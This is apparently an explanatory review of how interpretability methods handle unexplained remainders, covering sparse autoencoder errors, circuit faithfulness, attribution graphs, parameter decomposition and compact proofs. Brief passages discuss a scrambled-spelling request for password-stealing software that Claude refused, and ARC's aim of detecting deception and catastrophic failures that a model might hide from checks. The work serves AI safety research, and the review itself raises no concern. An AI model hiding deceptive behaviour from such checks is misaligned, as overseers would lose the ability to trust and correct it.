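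Olah and Jermyn give the best defence of existence claims in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024). They argue that some patterns are too complex to be noise or a fault of the instrument. The cells Robert Hooke drew under a microscope would be real even if he had also looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. They add that statistics can mislead too. In Anthropic's own work, summary statistics made one change to dictionary training look promising until researchers inspected the resulting latents.

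Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not have come from somewhere else. Their counterexample is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. These maps can look highly structured because the image itself is structured. Leavitt and Morcos use the same example and cite a finding that many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the network's parameters were randomised.

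Hooke's defence works for the claim that cells exist and for Gorton's curve detectors, which respond systematically to artificial curves of many orientations. It is weaker for a language-model latent that fires on a recognisable topic, because the pattern may come from the text rather than the network, as it can with SAEs fitted to untrained networks. Even good examples don't show how large the remainder is, because measuring it requires counting the uninteresting components too.

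### Giving every unit a place

Olah and others had already attempted such a count in 2020, when they surveyed the same five layers that Gorton later studied. They sorted all 1,056 neurons into families, such as curve detectors and colour-contrast detectors, and kept a group for neurons that fitted no family. Some of the families were defined for convenience, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. The newsletter Dynamically Typed highlighted their warning that the taxonomy might be "ultimately somewhat arbitrary".

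Still, reporting the leftover group proved useful. The survey left neuron 44 in the second layer uncategorised. Four years later, Gorton found that an SAE split it into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edge-like patterns. If the survey had shown only its clearest neurons, it would have left no record that this one needed explaining.

The early layers were also a favourable place to start. The group estimated at the time that it understood about 80 percent of early vision, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons.

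Automatic labelling can produce the same kind of record. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reports that 101 of 384 units in one layer of an image network match a concept, which leaves 283 without a label. A unit matches if the overlap between the area where it is active and the area the concept occupies is at least 0.04 of the area the two cover together. This threshold is low, and even the best "grass" unit has an overlap of only 0.08. DECODE likewise puts every latent in a category.

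### Advice from a survey of 138 studies

Lamsiyah and colleagues spread their reporting advice through their October 2026 survey instead of giving a checklist. They grade the evidence for each claim rather than for a whole paper. The evidence for a label is weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. It is moderate if the label predicts activity on new examples, including ones where the latent should be inactive. It is stronger if the label also holds up against near misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

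A success rate depends on which questions are counted. A 2024 study tested whether editing SAE latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. It used only the questions that each model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the answers, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model and 522 for another. This is a sensible way to select knowledge that a model reliably has, but a success rate on those questions can't be compared with one on the full set.

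They also separate "unassessed" from "explicitly not evaluated" and "not applicable", and none of the three counts as a negative result. The same distinction would help when reporting components. A latent can be unlabelled because nobody examined it, because a screen removed it or because three experts failed to explain it, and only in the last case has anyone seriously tried to explain it.

Another recommendation is to record how the dictionary's directions are scaled. Doubling the length of a latent's direction and halving the latent's activity leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A screen that drops latents whose activity never exceeds a fixed threshold could therefore keep a latent in one dictionary and drop an equivalent one from another.

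Lamsiyah and colleagues follow some of the advice in their survey. They report collecting 199 records, merging five duplicates and including 138 of the remaining 194, and they publish a register of their selection decisions.

### What a complete report would state

Most of this information takes only a few lines, and researchers usually have it already. A complete report on a decomposition would give:

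- the sampling frame, meaning the size of the whole dictionary, which components the researchers could have drawn, and whether they drew them at random
- the exclusions, with the number of components lost at each step and the rule that removed them
- the thresholds, with the full distribution of scores and the results for components whose meaning is already known
- the residual, measured on the same kind of data as the labels
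- the share of components without an accepted label, with those that nobody examined counted separately
- the failed attempts, including earlier designs that found nothing and, for circuit diagrams, the share of cases in which the method gave a useful account

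## What happens to the remainder when circuits are traced?

Researchers trace *circuits* to find out how a network gets from its input to its output, which labels for single components don't show. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers usually draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are components and the arrows show how strongly one node affects another.

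If the nodes are SAE latents, the diagram leaves out whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers therefore often add the residual as a node of its own, called an error node:

*activation = sum of what the active latents write + error*

With the error nodes in place, the later layers receive the original activations, so the diagram's output matches the model's exactly. Subtraction guarantees this match, however bad the dictionary is. In the "Wimbledon" example, the SAE rebuilt (8, 4, 4, 0) and the error node would supply (0, 0, 0, 2). An SAE that always returned zeros would have an error node of (8, 4, 4, 2), and its diagram would match the model just as well while explaining nothing. Error nodes are useful because researchers can measure how much of a behaviour depends on them.

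### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such diagrams for Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and the errors held 1 to 15 percent of the variance. They found a circuit in three steps:

1. Take pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score *m* for the behaviour, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
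2. For each latent and each error node, estimate how much *m* would change if that node took its value from the second input while everything else started from the first.
3. Keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, and then choose arrows in a similar way.

They then tested the circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value:

*faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no nodes) ÷ (m of the intact model − m with no nodes)*

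"No nodes" means every node has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a single neuron. So they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage, presumably because those errors affect only what one block adds, while everything from earlier layers passes through the residual stream.

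The error nodes aren't enough for the task either, since removing only a few latents from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with all the error nodes in place.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in most detail is much less faithful than the headline result suggests. It handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable for labelling, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. Their account of it is clear: some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the clause. But about four-fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside the diagram, and some of the 86 nodes inside it are error nodes. (Circuits of about this size did much better on average, perhaps because some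 of the other kinds of sentence are easier.)

### Removing the errors and restoring the latents

Another group of researchers later studied the error nodes for the same kind of sentence in Gemma 2 2B. They first found a problem with averaging faithfulness over sentences. When the model barely prefers the right verb, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become enormous. They therefore kept only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which the model was confident. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even that average is misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. (Marks and colleagues' formula averages *m* before dividing, so it is less exposed to this problem.)

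They then replaced the residual-stream errors on the last word before the verb with their averages, in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13, although all the latents were still computed as usual. When they kept the averaged errors but set about 25 important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their values from the intact model, faithfulness returned to roughly 0.75 to 0.85.

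The model therefore seems to need something in the earlier errors to compute those latents, and once the latents have the right values, the later errors matter much less. The researchers had suspected that the errors contained partial versions of a single "plural subject" latent that the model builds up over several layers. They weakened that hypothesis because restoring one latent wasn't enough. The errors might also contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned. Restoring latents can't show whether they do, because latents that encode whether the subject is plural give the later layers that information however the model lost it.

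A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation: removing the errors gives the later layers activations unlike those in training, which may be enough to make them fail. The errors would then matter only because they keep the activations normal. This would be especially plausible if the damage came from the nonlinear part of the error, which Engels and colleagues attribute mostly to the SAE's own mistakes. One of the researchers replied that swapping in the errors from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject pushes the model towards the other verb, which shouldn't happen if the errors contain no information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, though both effects could be present. Ablating the linear and nonlinear parts separately would be a good test, but the researchers had not run it.

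### How an attribution graph is built

An *attribution graph* traces a model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current version at Anthropic on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7 percent.
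2. **Replace the MLPs.** The transcoder's predictions take the place of the MLP outputs. In the research model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.)
3. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** Record the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. Do the same for the factors that rescale activations. Then add an error node wherever a prediction differs from the real MLP output. The outputs now match exactly.
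4. **Calculate the edges.** With those quantities fixed, each latent's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph.
5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. By default, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes.

Error nodes in these graphs affect later nodes but have no incoming edges. The graph doesn't show what produced them, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop at an error node.

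### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on errors with two scores, both based on influence. First, they take the absolute size of each edge and divide it by the total input to its target. This gives a matrix *A* of shares. The influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then an entry of

*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of the two scores. *Replacement* is the fraction of the paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through latents. *Completeness* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. In symbols, where *I(t)* is the influence of node *t*:

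*replacement = total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output*

*completeness = Σ I(t) × (1 − error share of t's input) ÷ Σ I(t)*

The first formula works because every path traced backwards ends at either a token or an error node, and the total influence of the tokens and error nodes is 1.

Suppose a path runs from a word through two latents to the output. At each of its three steps, 80 percent of the input comes from the previous node and 20 percent from an error. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Errors accumulate along a path, so a long path can have a low replacement score even when each step is well explained.

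This probably accounts for much of the difference between two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative. Both are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone". The graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer version and 3.7 in the per-layer version. However, cross-layer latents may shorten paths by skipping steps that the model really takes, in which case the graph scores higher but describes the model less accurately.

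A dictionary can also improve on other measures without improving its replacement score. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, replicated and extended the method on open models. When they fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to preserve its predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20 and the fraction of variance unexplained barely changed, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear path to the transcoders reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve replacement scores on GPT-2 either. The researchers suspect that the linear path passes earlier errors forward, which improves the reconstruction measure but not the replacement score.

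### From the full graph to the published diagram

Pruning creates a further remainder, since the scores count every removed node as an error. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this on a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that most readers see are smaller still. Researchers group similar latents by hand, label the groups and draw only the ones they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams often omit necessary but boring parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem". The scores therefore apply to a much larger graph than the one shown.

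Neuronpedia's versions of the scores are stricter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them so that only grouped latents count as explained. This comes closer to measuring what a reader could follow, though a group's label may still be wrong or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition, where they could check a latent on every pair of numbers up to 99. One latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it represented sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

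### What the scores don't count

Neither score penalises a graph for failing to explain attention. In one example, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" earlier. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the option "1945", but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Paths like these contain no error nodes, so they can raise the replacement score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

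The exact match also holds only while nothing is changed. The error nodes are constants recorded from one run, but in the real model the errors would change if an earlier latent did. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs better predicted which latents affect one another. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off.

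A graph with many gaps can still support a narrow claim if an experiment confirms it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an", which suggests that it had already selected the noun. Only a modest share of the influence on the output passed through such latents, but switching them off made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had used the wrong article.

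On other prompts, the errors hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input.

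Lindsey and colleagues write in their joint report that in many cases error nodes are too common to trace the important circuits. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's research, estimates that only about 25 percent of prompts yield a satisfying insight. This figure is a rough judgement rather than a score, and it would presumably vary with the choice of prompts.

### One circuit per task?

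A graph for one prompt may not describe how the model handles another. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how far circuits carry over, using five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the 10 percent of nodes with the highest estimated importance.

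Their measure of *consistency* is the share of nodes in an example's circuit that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. To measure *specificity*, they removed the nodes common to at least half of a task's examples and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing another task's common nodes. They did this with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Nodes | Method | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
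|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large parts were much the same across examples, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but hardly overlapped between examples. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

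The two methods also differed in which large parts they identified as important. Their circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of the nodes found in either, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. A circuit diagram may therefore depend as much on the method as on the task.

Consistency can be low even when the model solves every example the same way, because a dictionary may divide one job among many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Grouping such latents would make circuits more consistent, but a person would again have to judge which latents belong together.

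### Splitting weights instead of activations

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. Its remainder is therefore a set of weights that is the same for every input, whereas an SAE's residual is different on every token. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), penalises the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also give that difference a place in the equation. For each weight matrix *W*,

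*W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ*

Each product *uvᵀ* is a component that reads one direction and writes one direction, and *Δ* holds the leftover weights.

The sum is exact by construction, as it is with error nodes, but *Δ* is supposed to contribute nothing to the model's output, whereas an error node may contribute as much as the diagram needs. A second network estimates how important each component is on each token, from 0 to 1, and the importance of *Δ* is fixed at 0. Training then requires the model to give nearly the same output when the unimportant parts are wholly or partly switched off, in many combinations, including some chosen adversarially to do the most damage.

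Testing combinations matters because components can cancel each other out. If two components have opposite effects on the output, removing both may not change it, even though removing just one changes it a lot. The method should count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 live components, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token. The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to and from activations and holds more than half of the model's parameters.

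| What remains switched on | Loss | Share of training computation that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without *Δ* | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Dropping the leftover weights, *Δ*, raises the loss by only 0.01, so they do little on average. Also dropping the components that the method marks as unimportant on each token raises it by another 0.22. Most of the unexplained performance therefore comes from components that the method finds but wrongly marks as unimportant, at least in combination.

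In the adversarial test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst permitted combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, at which point the output had nothing to do with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. But the result means that "unimportant" holds only for typical combinations, while the definition requires it to hold for all of them.

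The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial testing seemed important for finding the right nodes, and that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods. Those methods usually set everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average, which tests only one combination of values.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey save a great deal of computation by decomposing only the weights that handle chosen inputs. One large component, which they leave unexplained, handles everything else. Researchers can instead train a model to have few non-zero weights, so that they can study each weight without decomposing anything. This leaves no weights over, but each weight still has to be explained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim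 (2026) found a single short description for only 12 to 31 percent of the weights in such a model.

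## Can a guarantee be proved despite an unexplained remainder?

When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant components, longer searches kept finding worse combinations. A search can't rule out an even worse combination, but a proof can. The proof has to put an upper limit on the harm the remainder can do, but it doesn't necessarily have to explain the remainder.

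### Typical values and worst values

Many of the tests in earlier sections replace the unexplained parts of a model with typical values, such as their averages, and check whether the model still works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use the values that do the most damage, a method they call *pessimal ablation*.

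Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its margin (the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one) is above zero. An explanation accounts for part of the margin. In this invented example, the unexplained part averages zero and always lies between −3 and 3.

| Input | Explained part | Unexplained part | Real margin | Margin with the average value | Margin with the worst value |
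|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |

The model gets all four inputs right, and so does the version that uses average values for the unexplained part. With the worst values, only A and B keep a positive margin, so a proof can guarantee an accuracy of at least 50 percent. This bound is pessimistic, but it holds for any values of the unexplained part within its limits. The test with average values guarantees nothing, because it would still have counted D as a success if the unexplained part on D had been −2, when the model would have been wrong.

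### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The models' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 0.9992. They all work in much the same way, attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

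The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, together with a mathematical argument that the result is valid for any weights. They measure a proof's length by the amount of computation the program needs. The main types are:

- **Brute force** runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.
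- **The cubic proof** checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so if the model is right on these sequences, it is also right on sequences that mix them. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.
- **Sub-cubic proofs** avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the most damaging one is present.
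- **Low-rank steps** simplify a matrix further. The one that determines attention consists almost entirely of a single pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. The proof calculates the effect of this pattern exactly and puts a limit on the rest. It can do the same for the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through attention.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
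|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, both low-rank steps | 0.610 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| The same, with naive limits on the errors | 0.0000034 | 2^22 | 2^13 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models. The last accuracy means being correct on about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million. Naive limits on the attention errors alone still guarantee an accuracy of 0.284. The collapse comes from using them on the direct path, which contributes almost nothing to the model's performance. A part that hardly matters in practice can therefore ruin a proof if the only available limit on it is loose.

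*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof splits the model into five tables with 12,800 entries in total. This fits the reported 2^14, since Gross and colleagues round to the nearest power of two. Unlike the fraction of variance unexplained, the measure counts a value equally whether it has a large effect or none.

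In the table, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions give worse guarantees, but they are also far shorter, and a more compressed description usually loses more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that understanding the model weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, better explanations gave better guarantees. The closer a model's attention matrix was to a single pattern, the higher the accuracy the low-rank proofs could guarantee.

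The cubic proof also remains practical for longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, but the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.884 in under two minutes.

Even a guaranteed accuracy of 0.953 leaves about 790,000 of the four-number inputs uncovered, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Someone choosing inputs maliciously could pick all of them from the uncovered ones. The proofs also treat the model's arithmetic as exact, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

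### How small errors add up

Worst-case limits become loose because a proof has to assume that all the errors have the same sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 100 unexplained terms, each contributing either 0.01 or −0.01 to a score. In the worst case they add up to 1.0. If each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. With 10,000 terms, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is 1. The worst case therefore becomes less realistic as the number of terms grows.

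Gross and colleagues give a real example from the attention scores of one model. After they removed the main patterns, the remaining error was the product of four matrices that looked like noise. The largest difference it could make between two attention scores was 1.85. Finding this out requires multiplying the matrices together, which is the expensive step that a short proof is supposed to avoid. They tried several ways to limit the difference:

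| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and limit the effect of the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the greatest stretch each matrix can produce | 43 |
| Limit the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

All five limits are correct, but the last is more than a thousand times too high. Using a limit of 97 instead of 5.7 reduced this model's guaranteed accuracy from 0.635 to 0.293.

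Some of the looseness comes from bounding related parts separately. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to a score when the last number is odd and subtracts 5 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. Their total is always zero, but a proof that adds the worst value of each gets −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

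Using such a trick requires knowing how the parts are related. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, better proof-writing tools would not be enough, because there may be no short proof to find.

### Later proofs

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the MLP of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The paper found that the 512 MLP neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing something like the area of one rectangle under a curve.

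This explanation let Yip and colleagues put an upper bound on the MLP's error without running every input. The approximation's actual error was 0.03 to 0.05 of the integral's typical size, while the proven bound was 0.48 to 0.70. Any bound below 1 counts as informative, but these are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers don't know an efficient way to account for this. Their result covers only one part of the MLP's calculation, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole model.

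In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025), the networks learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin on each pair.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
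4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The remainder here is the difference between the real network and the idealised one. Of 100 networks, 45 percent had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95 percent, and about half had a guarantee of zero percent. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The researchers inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent.

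An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of zero every time. Other researchers had tested that explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those tests on a network they knew the explanation couldn't fit, the results still supported it, so the tests were only weak evidence that it was right. But a guarantee of zero isn't strong evidence that an explanation is wrong, since the proof may have set the guarantee too low. The earlier explanation did describe some real properties of the neurons.

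Two papers pursue other kinds of guarantee. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention that hold for every small change to a given input within a set range. For example, they can check whether the same tokens keep receiving the most attention. This can rule out surprises near an input that someone has already examined, but not elsewhere. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

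The compact proofs above are for tiny networks. The modular addition transformer has roughly 210,000 weights, whereas language models commonly have billions. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list two mathematical obstacles to scaling up such proofs: noise, and computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Suggested remedies for noise include sampling, fine-tuning and heuristic arguments, which replace worst-case assumptions with ones such as independence.

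### When can errors be treated as independent?

In the example with 100 terms, the total is typically 0.1 only if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated. If each has a typical size *s* and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical total of *n* errors is

*s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))*

With *ρ* = 0.1, the typical total is 0.33 instead of 0.1. A nonzero average can increase the total even more. If each error averages 0.005, those averages alone contribute 0.5.

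Averages and correlations measured on a large sample of text are good evidence about similar text but poor evidence about rare inputs. Suppose all 100 errors have the same sign on one input in a billion and are independent otherwise. The correlation between them is then about one in a billion, too small to notice, but on that input they add up to 1.0.

Independence is easiest to justify for a network with random weights, because nothing has coordinated its parts. Training coordinates them by adjusting all the weights together to reduce the same loss. The resulting errors may cancel, in which case an estimate that assumes independence is too pessimistic. They may also share a cause, like the SAE errors in the previous section that seemed to carry information about a sentence's subject.

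Splitting a model into simple pieces doesn't solve this problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of checking for deception one neuron at a time. Every neuron would pass, because no single neuron can be deceptive, and any deception would come from how neurons interact. The pieces have to be harmless both individually and in combination.

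### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to estimate what a model will do from its weights, including how often it will fail catastrophically. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes *heuristic arguments* for this purpose. A heuristic argument is formal, like a proof, but it can assume that quantities are independent when nobody has shown how they are related, and someone can later overturn its conclusion by pointing out a relationship. ARC hopes that such arguments will be easier to find than either human-readable explanations or proofs.

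ARC's staff member illustrates the idea with prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers up to 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They check 1,000 of them and find that 520 have an even number and 480 have an odd number (invented figures). Ordinary sampling would estimate a difference of 4 percentage points across all the numbers. A heuristic estimate starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely and that one number gives no information about another. The checks then change the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so the estimated difference across all the numbers is 40 ÷ 2^30, which is practically zero.

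The heuristic estimate doesn't assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. This matters for AI systems because training, or the system itself, may have made the checked cases look unusually good. But the estimate could be badly wrong if its presumptions are false. ARC expects that some structure explains any such failure, and that someone could add that structure to the estimate as advice.

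For a neural network, a heuristic estimator starts by presuming that the weights are random. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an estimator given no arguments about the network's structure should predict the high loss of an untrained network. Each argument that explains some of the structure should lower the prediction. The gap between the predicted loss and the real loss would then indicate how much remains unexplained, somewhat like the shortfall in loss recovered.

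The best results so far are for networks whose weights really are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it:

1. Start with a known distribution of inputs, in this case independent normal variables.
2. For each layer, calculate the averages of the activations and how they vary together. The more accurate versions also track statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution.
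3. Drop all statistics above a chosen order *K*.
4. Read off the average output at the last layer.

The remainder here is the set of statistics dropped in step 3, and the researchers can predict how much error dropping them causes. In a random network with layers of width *n*, the average squared error falls roughly as 1/*n*^*K*, so with *K* = 3, doubling the width should reduce it to about an eighth.

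They tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 330,000 weights. It beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs, which sampling rarely encounters. That would be especially useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

However, the guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't rule out large errors on a particular network. A trained network could well have such errors, because training gives it structure that random networks lack. Earlier work showed that methods using a model's internals can beat simple sampling at estimating rare outputs, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. The team has since moved to simpler models, such as these random networks, to work on the theory.

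The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to handle trained models by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. An ARC staff member argues that examining only the finished weights could fail. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of them could recover how the network works. ARC's plan depends on turning structure into advice for the estimator, and the staff member says ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of this that it fully understands.

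## Does the remainder undermine safety claims?

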